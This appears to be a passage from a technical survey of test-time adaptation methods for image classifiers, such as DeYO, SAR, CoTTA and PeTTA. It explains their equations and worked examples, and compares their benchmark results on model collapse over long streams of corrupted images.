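The same work proposes DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), which adds a test of whether the model used the shape of the object. The method cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and runs the model again. Shuffling keeps most colours and textures but breaks up outlines. The score is the fall in the probability of the class originally predicted:

$$d = p_{\hat y}(\text{image}) - p_{\hat y}(\text{shuffled image}).$$

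Suppose the traffic classifier assigns a 90% probability to a cyclist. If the probability is still 85% after the shuffle, $d = 0.05$, and the classifier was probably relying on the red surface of the cycle lane. If it drops to 30%, $d = 0.60$, and the outline mattered. DeYO trains only on images with low entropy and a high $d$, and weights each by the sum of $e^d$ and an entropy term like ETA's. This requires one more forward pass.

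The argument for this test starts from a linear classifier with two kinds of useful feature: those like shape, which correlate with the label in both training and use, and those like background, which correlate with it only in training. Entropy depends on the total score, regardless of which kind of feature produced it. If the training-only features dominate in an image, an entropy-minimization step on that image brings the average scores of the two classes closer together, even if the prediction was confident.

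On Waterbirds, DeYO raised worst-group accuracy to 73.9%. On ImageNet-C it reached 48.6%, only 0.8 points above EATA, which makes sense if background clues matter less there. The test is also less suitable for classes that people recognise by texture or colour, since shuffling the image may leave a correct prediction unchanged, and the filter would then reject the sample.

DeYO does not reliably prevent failures either. With a ResNet-50 that used group normalisation and received one image at a time, its accuracy averaged 44.4% over the fifteen corruptions, well above the frozen model's 30.6%. But in fog it averaged 20.7%, while the frozen model scored 33.6%. The spread between DeYO's fog runs was 26.8 points, so some must have gone well and others very badly. The model was tested on one corruption at a time, so each test used far fewer images than a CCC run.

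Improving the confidence estimates a filter depends on can also make it more reliable. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA by separating uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the image and adjusting the model's confidence accordingly. COME (2025) changes the objective to try to stop entropy minimisation from making the model more confident in wrong answers. When Lim and colleagues added COME to ETA, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 6.3% on CCC-Easy and from 19.0% to 0.6% on CCC-Medium.

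### Memories balanced by class

A camera on a motorway may record only cars for several minutes. Training on each batch from that period biases the model towards predicting "car", even if every label is right. NOTE (Gong et al., 2022) and RoTTA (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) address this by training the model on a small memory of recent images instead of the latest batch.

Suppose the memory has 60 slots and is full of cars when the first cyclist arrives. The cyclist replaces one of the cars, because "car" is the class with the most entries. More cyclists and pedestrians replace further cars, until each class has about 20 slots. NOTE removes a random image from the largest class, while RoTTA chooses one based on how old each image is and how uncertain the model was about it.

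The memory is balanced by predicted class because the true labels are unavailable. If the model classifies every cyclist as a car, images of cyclists and cars share the "car" slots, and a memory that looks balanced may contain no image labelled "cyclist". As the model predicts fewer classes, the memory loses the information needed to correct the model's errors.

In Lim and colleagues' experiments, RoTTA scored 29.1% on CIN-C, above the frozen model's 18.0%. On CCC it scored 2.28% against the frozen model's 33.9% at the easy level, 1.76% against 16.9% at the medium level, and 0.69% against 1.3% at the hard level. None of the nine runs at the easy level averaged more than 3.3%.

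On a stream that repeated four corruptions, RoTTA's accuracy rose from 12.5% on the first visit to 21.9% on the seventh, after 140,000 images, and then fell to 13.0% by the twentieth. It was still well above the frozen model's 3.1% when the stream ended. The memory did not prevent this decline, but the results don't show that it was the cause, because RoTTA also uses a slowly changing teacher and its own way of estimating normalisation statistics.

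### ETA on long streams

Two groups have published results for ETA on CCC with a ResNet-50. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent over nine runs at each level.

| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Press and colleagues | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| ETA, Press and colleagues | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| Frozen, Lim and colleagues | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA, Lim and colleagues | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.32 |

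On the easy level, ETA scored 41.4% in the experiments of Press and colleagues, below the 42.6% of statistics-only adaptation. After 7.5 million images, its learned scales and shifts had therefore done slightly more harm than good on average, though far less harm than Tent's.

Both groups found collapse at the hard level. Lim and colleagues tracked ten of the 1,000 classes through such a run, in which all classes were equally common. ETA predicted a varied mix at first, then the variety suddenly shrank, and by the end it predicted none of the ten. The similarity test, which should reject images from any class predicted disproportionately often, did not prevent this. This may be partly because all images share the same scales and shifts. A rejected image does not change the weights, but updates from other images still change how the model classifies it.

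At the medium level, the two results are hard to reconcile. The individual runs of Lim and colleagues range from 3.4% to 28.4%. Seven of the nine finished above the frozen model, and the other two used the same random ordering of corruptions at different speeds. A few unlucky orderings cannot explain the result of Press and colleagues, whose nine runs evidently all collapsed, since their mean was 1.1% with a spread of only 0.43 points.

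They must also have collapsed early. A score of 1.1% on 7.5 million images means about 82,500 correct answers. Even if all of these came in the first 750,000 images, accuracy over that stretch would have been only 11%, below the frozen model's 17.3%. Yet ETA averaged 43.8% on the 750,000 images of CIN-C in the same set of experiments. The collapse would therefore have shown on CCC-Medium even if it were only as long as CIN-C, so the images themselves or their order must matter as well as their number.

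The published descriptions show some possible reasons for the gap. The two groups' frozen models should perform identically, but they differ by 0.4 points on CCC-Medium, which suggests small differences in the images, source weights or preprocessing. The *RDumb* paper names Adam as the optimiser in its method description but SGD, which ETA originally used, in its experimental setup. It also defines the running average in the similarity test as the plain mean of all earlier predictions, whereas Niu and colleagues use an average that mostly reflects the last few dozen batches.

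That last difference could be important. Suppose the model has made balanced predictions for 5,000 steps, and then one class triples its share from 0.1% to 0.3%. With the recent average, the class passes the 0.16% limit after 4 steps, and the filter starts to drop its confident predictions. With the plain mean, this takes about 2,000 steps. If the code followed the published formula, the similarity test would have become steadily less responsive as the stream went on. (If it followed the original implementation, this explanation fails, and the gap is still a puzzle.)

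Running both versions of the code on the same stream and swapping one component at a time would show why their results differ. Until someone does this, neither 1.1% nor 19.0% should be treated as ETA's definitive score on CCC-Medium. A newer method's advantage over ETA there could be modest or enormous, depending on which figure is used. It is safer to compare methods that one group has run in the same code, and to rerun the baseline before claiming an improvement.

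The network also matters. With a vision transformer, Lim and colleagues found that ETA scored 45.1%, 33.7% and 1.2%, below the frozen model's 54.9%, 41.7% and 14.8% at every level. So even the implementation that gave the better result for a ResNet-50 does not make ETA safe in general.

### Could a filter bound the damage?

A filter that rejected every image would prevent collapse, but the model would learn nothing from the test data. Its weights would stay at their source values, so a network with group or layer normalisation would match the frozen baseline exactly, and one with batch normalisation would match statistics-only adaptation.

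In the test with severe noise, ETA's filter accepted 38% of the images, or about 24 in an average batch of 64, so most batches still updated the model. ETA also gives the accepted images weights above 1 and uses the same learning rate as Tent. The filter selects which images update the model but doesn't limit how far those updates can move it over a long stream.

Stricter rejection later in the stream does not repair earlier damage. If the model had collapsed completely and predicted "geyser" with full confidence for every image, the similarity test would reject everything once the running average reflected this. DeYO would also reject everything, since shuffling the patches would no longer change the prediction. Both filters would be right to reject each image, but the bad weights would then stay unchanged and the collapse would persist indefinitely. Recovery requires an operation that moves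 the weights back, which filtering does not provide.

One could use the frozen source model to select the images, so that the filter does not loosen as the adapted model grows more confident. This removes one feedback loop, but the source model also makes confident mistakes, and under a lasting shift it may keep making the same ones. In the simplified classifier that Hoang and colleagues analysed, a persistent share of wrong labels was enough to cause drift in the wrong direction, whatever the update rate. A more accurate filter should lower that share and delay the drift. Guaranteeing that the model won't drift would require keeping the share below a limit that nobody can calculate for a deep network without labels.

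A method can also stop updating the model after a fixed number of steps. On single, unchanging corruptions, Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, and then slowly got worse even though its filter was still running. Stopping at that point would have kept most of the benefit. On a real road, however, those 200 steps might all happen in morning fog, and the model would then have to classify images of afternoon rain using scales and shifts learned from the fog.

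## Making each update less sensitive to bad samples

Some confident mistakes get through any filter, so a builder can also change how the model learns from the images it accepts, as SAR ("sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation") does. Niu and colleagues designed SAR after seeing gradient norms surge as models collapsed. When they compared each prediction's entropy with the size of the gradient it produced, they found that dropping high-entropy images removed some of the large gradients, but that some low-entropy images produced large gradients too. An entropy threshold cannot single out those low-entropy images, so SAR keeps them and tries to make the model less sensitive to them.

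### The sharpness-aware step

Tent minimises entropy at the current weights. SAR minimises the highest entropy within a small distance of them. If $\theta$ stands for the trainable scales and shifts, and $H(\theta)$ for the average entropy of the accepted images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} H(\theta + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights and the radius $\rho$ limits its length.

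The inner problem is to find the small change that raises entropy most. For small changes, $H(\theta+\epsilon) \approx H(\theta) + \epsilon \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $H$ at $\theta$. Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that points along $g$ makes this largest:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The outer problem needs the derivative of $H(\theta + \hat\epsilon)$ with respect to $\theta$. Because $\hat\epsilon$ itself depends on $\theta$, the exact derivative includes second derivatives of the entropy. SAR leaves these out to save computation. One step then goes like this:

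1. The filter drops every image whose entropy exceeds $0.4 \ln C$, the threshold that ETA also uses. SAR has no similarity test and no weights.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient $g$ for the remaining images.
3. The method moves the weights temporarily to $\theta + \hat\epsilon$, where entropy is higher.
4. It runs the same images again and computes a second gradient, $g'$, at that point.
5. It returns to $\theta$ and takes the real step from there: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g'$.

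The second pass adds little time because it covers only the accepted images. Of 50,000 photographs with Gaussian noise, 12,710 passed the filter, and the run took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

The earlier example with two cyclists shows what the detour does. An ordinary first step raises the "car" logit by 0.147 and lowers "cyclist" by 0.004. Now take a radius of 0.5. The temporary move lowers "car" by 0.36 and raises "pedestrian" by 0.35. There the distant cyclist is only 59% "car", down from 70%, while the near one is 53% "cyclist" and 25% "car". The wrong prediction is less dominant at this point, and the gradient now raises "car" by 0.080 and "cyclist" by 0.043. "Car" still gains on "cyclist", but by 0.04 instead of 0.15. (With SAR's own radius of 0.05 it gains 0.14, though a radius chosen for thousands of weights means little for three.)

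### What flatness protects against

A minimum is *flat* if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and *sharp* if it rises quickly. Suppose entropy near a minimum equals $\tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum, and a bad batch pushes the weights 0.1 away. Entropy then rises by 0.5 at a sharp minimum with $a = 100$, but by only 0.005 at a flat one with $a = 1$. Niu and colleagues justify SAR on these grounds, arguing that noisy updates should matter less if the model is in a flat region.

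A short calculation makes the effect more precise. If $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the entropy, the gradient at the temporary point is approximately

$$g' \approx g + \rho\, \frac{A g}{\|g\|} = \nabla\big(H + \rho \|g\|\big).$$

To first order, SAR minimises entropy plus a penalty on the gradient norm. SAR was motivated by the observation that this norm rises sharply as collapse begins. The penalty fits that observation because it pushes weights away from the rise if they have not yet passed it.

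The gradient norm falls to almost zero once the model has collapsed. Small changes to the weights then hardly alter the entropy, so the collapsed state is a flat minimum. Once the gradient norm has passed its peak, minimizing the penalty and minimizing the entropy both push the model toward collapse. The sharpness-aware step can make the model less likely to collapse, but it doesn't help the model recover, and there is little reason to expect it to provide a bound.

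Niu and colleagues also plotted the entropy around the adapted weights and found a wider low-entropy area with SAR than with Tent. For the ResNet-50, they used Tent's weights from batch 120, just before it collapsed, and SAR's from the end of the test set, so the two plots show different stages of adaptation. The plots also give little information about accuracy.

### Why not simply clip the gradient?

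One remedy for large gradients is to limit their size, either by capping each component separately (clipping by value) or by scaling down the whole vector when it is too long (clipping by norm). Niu and colleagues tried both with a vision transformer on photographs that had severe shot noise, which looks like grain, and were sorted by class. Without adaptation, the model's accuracy on these photographs was 6.7%.

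With loose gradient limits (0.005 by value or 1.0 by norm), the model still collapsed. With tight limits (0.001 or 0.1), it remained stable but barely improved on the frozen model, whereas SAR reached 47.6%. Gradient sizes also differ between networks and between corruptions, so a limit that suits one may not suit another. SAR's radius seems easier to set because, on the same photographs, every value from 0.03 to 0.10 gave between 47.2% and 47.7%, although 0.01 gave 40.3%.

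Niu and colleagues add that a clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true one. This is true of clipping by value, which turns the gradient (3, 0.5) into (1, 0.5) if the limit is 1. Clipping by norm shortens a batch's gradient without changing its direction, but it limits only how far the weights move at each step, not the total distance they move over a long stream. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, a norm limit of 0.1 allows a movement of 0.001 per step, which could add up to 117 units over the 117,000 steps of a CCC run. SAR doesn't limit the total distance either. Its temporary move has a fixed length, but its real step grows with the second gradient and has no limit.

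### Batch, group and layer normalisation

SAR is meant for networks without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over the batch, so the result for one image depends on the others. Suppose one channel of the traffic classifier averages 2 for cars and 0 for cyclists. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1, so after subtraction cars average +1 and cyclists −1. In a batch of only cars, the mean is 2, so the cars average 0 and the signal that identified them is lost. Very small batches cause similar trouble, as do batches that mix fog, noise and blur, because the overall mean is wrong for all three.

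Group normalisation and *layer normalisation* avoid these problems because they work within a single image. Layer normalisation takes the mean and variance over all the features of one input. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on three networks under conditions that disrupt batch statistics, at the highest severity. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Frozen | Tent, classes in order | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, fifteen corruptions mixed |
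|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |

Batch normalisation did worst in every column. Larger batches helped with mixed corruptions, but even with batches of 1,024, the first network reached only 16.4% accuracy, below its accuracy when frozen.

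Removing the dependence on the batch did not prevent collapse, however. The ResNet-50 with group normalisation fell below its frozen accuracy in all three tests. With mixed corruptions at severity 3, Tent lowered its accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1%, while the accuracy of the network with batch normalisation rose from 39.7% to 41.1%.

The three networks differ in other ways besides normalisation, such as how they were trained. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalisation, dropped from 47.7% to 29.4% under Tent when the classes came in order, so layer normalisation can't fully explain why the vision transformer did so well on that stream. This suggests that batch normalisation causes one kind of failure on irregular streams, and that entropy minimisation can cause another even in networks without batch normalisation.

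### Which part of SAR does the work

The complete method has a third part, an emergency reset that returns the trained weights to their source values when average entropy becomes suspiciously low. Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on streams in which the classes came in order. The results below are for the vision transformer, in per cent, and the mean covers fifteen corruptions, each tested separately.

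| | Mean | Shot noise | Snow | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 29.9 | 6.7 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| Entropy minimisation alone | 47.6 | 1.9 | 10.1 | 14.7 |
| With the filter | 53.1 | 35.7 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| With the filter and the sharpness-aware step | 54.5 | 47.6 | 19.7 | 22.1 |
| With the filter, the step and the reset | 58.2 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.3 |

The filter provided 5.5 points of the total 10.6-point gain, the reset 3.7 and the sharpness-aware step 1.4. Nearly all of the step's contribution came from shot noise and snow. On the other thirteen corruptions, the step changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The gain on snow could be partly luck, since the full method's accuracy on snow had a spread of 7.1 points over three runs in the main comparison.

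On this network, the reset, which discards the updates altogether, changed the results only on snow and frost, but these were the worst cases and adaptation failed on both without it. Without the reset, accuracy on frost was below the frozen baseline. Accuracy on snow was slightly above its baseline of 15.8%, so it had not collapsed by that measure, but it was still about 30 points lower than with the reset.

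The sharpness-aware step helped more on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation. The filter raised mean accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7%, adding the step raised it to 37.0%, and adding the reset made no further difference. More than half of the step's gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 2.4% to 49.3%. When the vision transformer received one image at a time, the step also raised mean accuracy, from 50.5% to 55.7%. However, it lowered accuracy on frost from 47.8% to 40.9%, and the reset then raised it to 50.7%.

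With all three safeguards active, the ResNet-50 still scored below its frozen baseline on five of the fifteen corruptions. It scored 22.5% on snow, compared with 40.4% for the frozen model, and 9.2% on elastic distortion (which warps the image), compared with 18.7%. The reset did not trigger in either case because entropy never fell low enough.

When Niu and colleagues added only the reset to Tent, the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.3%, about as much as it did with the filter. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the 30.6% it reached when frozen. After a reset, a model can make the same bad updates again and so spend much of its time performing badly.

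SAR's fourth safeguard, which the component test does not isolate, is to leave the last layers of the network untrained, because changes there do more damage to what the source model learned. On mixed corruptions, the ResNet-50 scored 33.5% with "entropy alone" in the component test but 13.4% with Tent in the main comparison, where all the normalisation layers were trainable. If the component test kept the last layers fixed throughout, as seems likely, this restriction could explain most of the 20-point gap. It would be worth testing separately, since it adds no computation.

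### SAR on a long stream

Class-ordered streams are difficult but short. Lim and colleagues ran SAR on the longer CCC benchmark. The table compares SAR's mean accuracies, in per cent, with those Press and colleagues measured for statistics-only adaptation.

| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline, Lim and colleagues | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| SAR, Lim and colleagues | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
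| Statistics-only adaptation, Press and colleagues | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |

Unlike ETA, SAR finished above the frozen baseline at every level. But statistics-only adaptation, which trains no parameters, scored about 5 points higher than SAR at each level. The two results come from different groups' code, but the groups' frozen models differ by at most 0.4 points, so the gap is probably real. It suggests that on this network, SAR's learned scales and shifts did more harm than good over 7.5 million images. The averages cannot show whether the harm built up slowly or came in episodes that the reset ended.

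COME and REM, both from 2025, instead alter the entropy loss itself so that it strengthens wrong predictions less. Lim and colleagues class both as methods without a safeguard against collapse. On CCC, COME made ETA collapse even at the easy level, which supports that classification. A loss that reduces overconfidence on each image can still let small biases accumulate across images.

### Penalising biased and redundant features

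Niu and colleagues later looked for a more direct way to stop one class from dominating the predictions. *Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR with two penalties on the network's internal features, which are the numbers that the last layer converts into class scores. The extended method is called SAR².

Both penalties use *class centroids*, the average features of the images assigned to each class. The method stores one centroid per class. When a batch contains images that the model labels "cyclist", the stored cyclist centroid moves nine-tenths of the way towards their average, and the centroids for absent classes don't change. Storing the centroids lets the penalties work even on a batch of one image. A long run of real cars also doesn't count as bias, because "car" still has only one centroid.

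The first penalty, *inequity*, averages all the centroids and classifies the result. An average of every class should look like no class in particular. If the classifier gives it probabilities $q_c$, the penalty is

$$I = \ln C + \sum_c q_c \ln q_c ,$$

which is zero when all the probabilities are equal and $\ln C$ when one class has everything. For the traffic classifier, probabilities of 80% car, 10% cyclist and 10% pedestrian give $I = 0.46$.

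The second, *redundancy*, measures how far different features duplicate each other:

$$R = \frac{1}{D-1} \sum_{i \ne j} r_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ across the centroids. If two features always rise and fall together, they carry the same information, and the classifier has less to distinguish classes with. SAR² adds weighted versions of $I$ and $R$ to the entropy loss and takes a sharpness-aware step for each. It waits until about 100 classes have a centroid before it starts updating.

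An older remedy penalises the model when its average *prediction* over a batch is uneven across classes. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, a perfectly even average gives each class a total probability of only 0.064 across the batch, so the penalty pushes down confident predictions, including correct ones. The inequity penalty still lets the model be certain about individual images. When Niu and colleagues added each penalty to Tent on ordinary shuffled streams, accuracy averaged over two networks rose from 36.5% to 46.0% with the older penalty and to 54.1% with the inequity penalty.

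They found further evidence that an initial skew leads to collapse. In most of eight failed runs, Tent ended up predicting the class that the source model's average features already favoured. Reducing the two penalties on six random batches before adaptation raised Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 2.6% to 33.5% with the group-normalised ResNet-50. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation, because they changed the starting condition and then ran the same method.

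The paper's hardest test applies fifteen corruptions one after another, with the classes in order and no scheduled resets. Mean accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| DeYO | 9.7 | 43.2 |
| SAR | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| SAR² | 49.3 | 63.4 |

On the ResNet-50, SAR scored lower on average than the frozen model, while SAR² beat the frozen model on fourteen corruptions and was 0.1 points behind on the other. Some of SAR²'s advantage over SAR may come from its learning rate, which is four times as high for this network and five times as high for the transformer. The penalties presumably make the larger steps safe, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the learning rate. SAR² takes 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR.

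Neither penalty rules out collapse. The centroids depend on predicted labels, as do the class-balanced memories of NOTE and RoTTA. The inequity penalty also shares a weakness with entropy. Its gradient with respect to the class scores vanishes once the classifier is completely certain about the average centroid, so the penalty has to correct the bias before that point.

Niu and colleagues report that the emergency reset never fired for SAR² in any of their experiments and fired only three times for SAR, all on the vision transformer. The lack of a reset is weak evidence that a model stayed stable. In the long run on the ResNet-50, SAR's accuracy dropped to 3.0% on zoom blur and 0.9% on pixelated images, where the frozen model scored 24.9% and 28.4%, and no reset followed. SAR scored 70.6% on brightened images in between, so the low accuracy was not permanent. SAR²'s accuracy on each corruption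 is better evidence, but it covers only one pass through fifteen corruptions, which is much shorter than a CCC run.

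## Averaging weights over time with a teacher and a student

SAR and SAR² make each step less sensitive to bad samples, but every step still changes the model that makes the next predictions. To reduce this feedback, a teacher whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's can label the data for the student. A batch that harms the student then has little immediate effect on the labels.

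Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, used this arrangement in CoTTA. Teacher and student both start from the source weights. Each batch then goes like this:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities for every image. These are the system's output and also the student's labels.
2. The student takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy between its own probabilities and the teacher's.
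3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student:

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha\cdot\text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{student}.$$

Each gradient step changes the student's logit for a class in proportion to the teacher's probability for that class minus the student's. If the student gives "car" 80% and the teacher gives it 70%, a step of size 1 lowers the student's "car" logit by 0.10. Entropy minimisation would have made the student more confident, so soft labels from a teacher remove one source of runaway confidence. But when the teacher and student give the same probabilities for an image, the student learns nothing from it, even if both are wrong.

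### How long the teacher remembers

After $n$ steps, the source weights still make up a share $\alpha^n$ of the teacher. Half of an old state is therefore gone after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \alpha}$$

steps, which is 693 for $\alpha = 0.999$. With 64 images per batch, that is about 44,000 images, or 25 minutes of a camera's output at 30 frames a second. With $\alpha = 0.99$ the half-life is 69 steps, and with 0.9999 it is 6,931.

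Suppose something pushes the traffic classifier's student into a bad state in which the shift for "car" is 1 instead of 0. The student now calls the near cyclist a car with 59% confidence. If it stays in that state, a teacher with $\alpha = 0.999$ follows it like this:

| Steps the student stays wrong | How far the teacher has moved | Near cyclist, according to the teacher: car / cyclist |
|---|---|---|
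| 20 | 2% | 35% / 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 37% / 48% |
| 441 | 36% | 43% / 43% |
| 693 | 50% | 47% / 41% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 56% / 34% |

A student that recovers after 20 steps barely changes the teacher, but if the student stays wrong for more than 441 steps, the teacher becomes wrong too. Setting $\alpha = 0.9999$ would delay this to 4,411 steps but not prevent it.

The example leaves out the teacher's influence on the student. At first the teacher still labels the near cyclist correctly, which pulls the student back toward the correct label. The student is more likely to stay wrong where the teacher is wrong too. The teacher starts as a copy of the source model, so it starts with the same confident mistakes, such as labeling the distant cyclist "car" with 70% confidence.

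Averaging keeps the teacher from moving farther from the source weights than the student has, because the teacher is always a weighted mean of the source weights and the student's past weights. This helps little if nothing limits how far the student moves.

A slower teacher also learns more slowly. For the source weights to still make up half of the teacher's average at the end of a CCC run of 117,000 steps, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.999994. With that $\alpha$, the teacher would move only 0.6% of the way towards the student during a typical transition on CCC-Medium.

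### Labels averaged over altered copies

To make the teacher's labels more accurate, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of an image when the frozen source model's confidence is below a threshold. The alterations include colour changes, blur, noise and mirroring. When the source model is confident, CoTTA uses the teacher's prediction for the original image, because Wang and colleagues found that altering such images sometimes reduced accuracy.

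Suppose the teacher predicts 70% car, 20% cyclist and 10% pedestrian for a foggy image, but its predictions for "car" on four altered copies are 70%, 40%, 30% and 40%. If "pedestrian" stays at 10%, the average is 45% car and 45% cyclist, and the student no longer learns that the object is probably a car. Averaging helps only with errors that vary between copies, so if the teacher wrongly labels every copy "car", the average will also be "car".

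Wang and colleagues tested the parts of CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images for each of fifteen severe corruptions in turn. Statistics-only adaptation had an error of 20.4% and Tent 20.7%. The teacher alone lowered this to 18.3%, and averaging over altered copies lowered it to 17.4%. (CoTTA's random restoration of source weights brought it to 16.2%.)

They concluded that errors still accumulated without restoration. On the twelfth corruption, contrast, the averaging version had an error of 13.6%, compared with 12.1% for a version of Tent that returned to the source weights at each new corruption. But the evidence for a general decline is mixed. The averaging version was a percentage point worse than statistics-only adaptation on brightness and contrast, but 4 to 9 points better on the next three corruptions. A stream of 150,000 images is too short to show whether it would decline in the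 long run.

### Plain teachers on longer streams

Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) combines a teacher and a student with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Press and colleagues found that it averaged 21.8% accuracy on CIN-C, above the frozen model's 18.0%. On CCC it scored 7.5%, 2.7% and 0.67% at the three levels, all below the frozen model. It did slightly better than Tent, even with a learning rate twenty times as high. Press and colleagues don't say how RPL updates its teacher, so these results are only indirect evidence about running averages.

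Hoang and colleagues tested this more directly by running a teacher with $\alpha = 0.999$ and a small class-balanced memory, but nothing to keep it near the source model. In their recurring streams, images of the same class tend to arrive together. The DomainNet stream moves from photographs to clip art, paintings and sketches. The table gives error rates in per cent on the first and twentieth visits. The last row shows PeTTA (persistent test-time adaptation), which adds safeguards to the plain teacher.

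| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 43.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain teacher | 23.5 → 55.5 | 40.2 → 72.9 | 52.3 → 92.1 | 66.9 → 98.7 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 → 70.3 | 35.5 → 84.5 | 44.3 → 85.3 | 68.3 → 99.6 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 → 23.0 | 35.8 → 35.2 | 43.8 → 42.9 | 65.3 → 60.2 |

The plain teacher ended up less accurate than the frozen model on all four datasets. On ImageNet-C, its error fell to 61.9% on the second visit, then rose to 72.7% and 93.6% on the next two. It collapsed there after about five of its half-lives, but took about thirty to become less accurate than the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C. The half-life therefore measures how quickly the teacher follows the student, but does not predict when the student will go wrong.

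### What drives the drift in a simple classifier

PeTTA grew out of the two-class analysis mentioned earlier, in which a classifier learns from its own partly wrong labels. For example, a single measurement might be centred at 0 for cars and at 2 for cyclists, with both classes equally common and equally spread. The classifier starts with perfect estimates of each class's centre and variance. It assigns each image to the more likely class, then moves its estimates towards the images it has just labelled.

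Hoang and colleagues then let errors run in one direction only. Every car gets the right label, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the images labelled "car" actually show cyclists. (They call this the false negative rate.) If $p_0$ is the true share of cars, the share of images labelled "car" is

$$\hat p_0 = \frac{p_0}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 10\%$ the classifier labels 56% of images "car". Collapse is complete when $\varepsilon$ reaches 50%, the true share of cyclists, and the classifier labels every image "car".

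The images labelled "car" have an average of $2\varepsilon$, so the estimated centre for "car" moves in that direction. Let $G$ be the true gap between the classes, $d$ the distance from the estimated "car" centre to the true cyclist centre, and $\beta = 1-\alpha$ the update rate. As long as the estimate lies between the two true centres, one step changes $d$ on average by

$$d_t - d_{t-1} = \beta\, p_0 \left(G - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\varepsilon_t}\right).$$

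The estimate drifts towards the cyclists whenever $\varepsilon_t > 1 - d_{t-1}/G$, that is, when the share of wrong labels exceeds the fraction of the gap that the estimate has already crossed. The update rate affects only how fast it drifts. Classes that are close together are at greater risk because the same displacement crosses more of a small gap. After twenty visits to CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled most animals "deer" and most vehicles "airplane", and classes with similar features in the source model tended to merge.

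Collapse requires the inequality to hold for long enough and the error share to keep rising. With a constant $\varepsilon$ of 30%, the inequality holds at every step, but the estimate only approaches a point 30% of the way across the gap and the classifier still labels 29% of images "cyclist". Hoang and colleagues include both requirements in their condition for collapse, but in their proof they assert the rise in error share instead of deriving it from the classifier's behaviour.

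A plausible reason is that the boundary lies midway between the two estimated centres, so it moves as the "car" centre moves. The boundary starts at 1.0, with 16% of cyclists on the wrong side. If the "car" centre reaches 0.6, the boundary moves to 1.3 and that share rises to 24%. In a simulation with 6,000 points, Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct "cyclist" labels at each step, and the two clusters merged into one. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

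The theory explains how a collapse can reinforce itself, but only under strong assumptions: class proportions and the data distribution never change, the classifier starts out perfect, and no car is ever labelled a cyclist. In a real classifier, errors in that direction could offset some of the drift. The theorem also describes the classifier without PeTTA's safeguards, so it doesn't prove a limit on how badly PeTTA can fail. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regularisation cannot rigorously guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

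### How PeTTA slows the teacher

No one can measure $\varepsilon$ without labels, so PeTTA measures how far the network's features have moved. Before deployment, it stores the mean $\mu_0$ and variance of the source model's features for each class. During adaptation it keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ of the features of images that receive each label. For each class, the divergence is

$$\gamma = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(\mu_{t,i}-\mu_{0,i})^2}{\sigma_{0,i}^2}\right),$$

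where $i$ runs over the features and $\sigma_{0,i}^2$ is the source variance. If there were only one feature, a shift of half a standard deviation would give $\gamma = 0.22$, and a shift of two would give 0.98. Small shifts also add up. If each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features shifted by only 0.05 standard deviations, $\gamma$ would be 0.994.

PeTTA averages $\gamma$ over the classes predicted in the batch and uses the result, $\bar\gamma$, in two ways:

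- It multiplies the teacher's update rate by $1-\bar\gamma$. A half-life of 693 steps becomes 1,386 at $\bar\gamma = 0.5$ and 6,931 at $\bar\gamma = 0.9$.
- It multiplies a penalty on the student's distance from the source weights by $\bar\gamma$, so the penalty grows as the features diverge.

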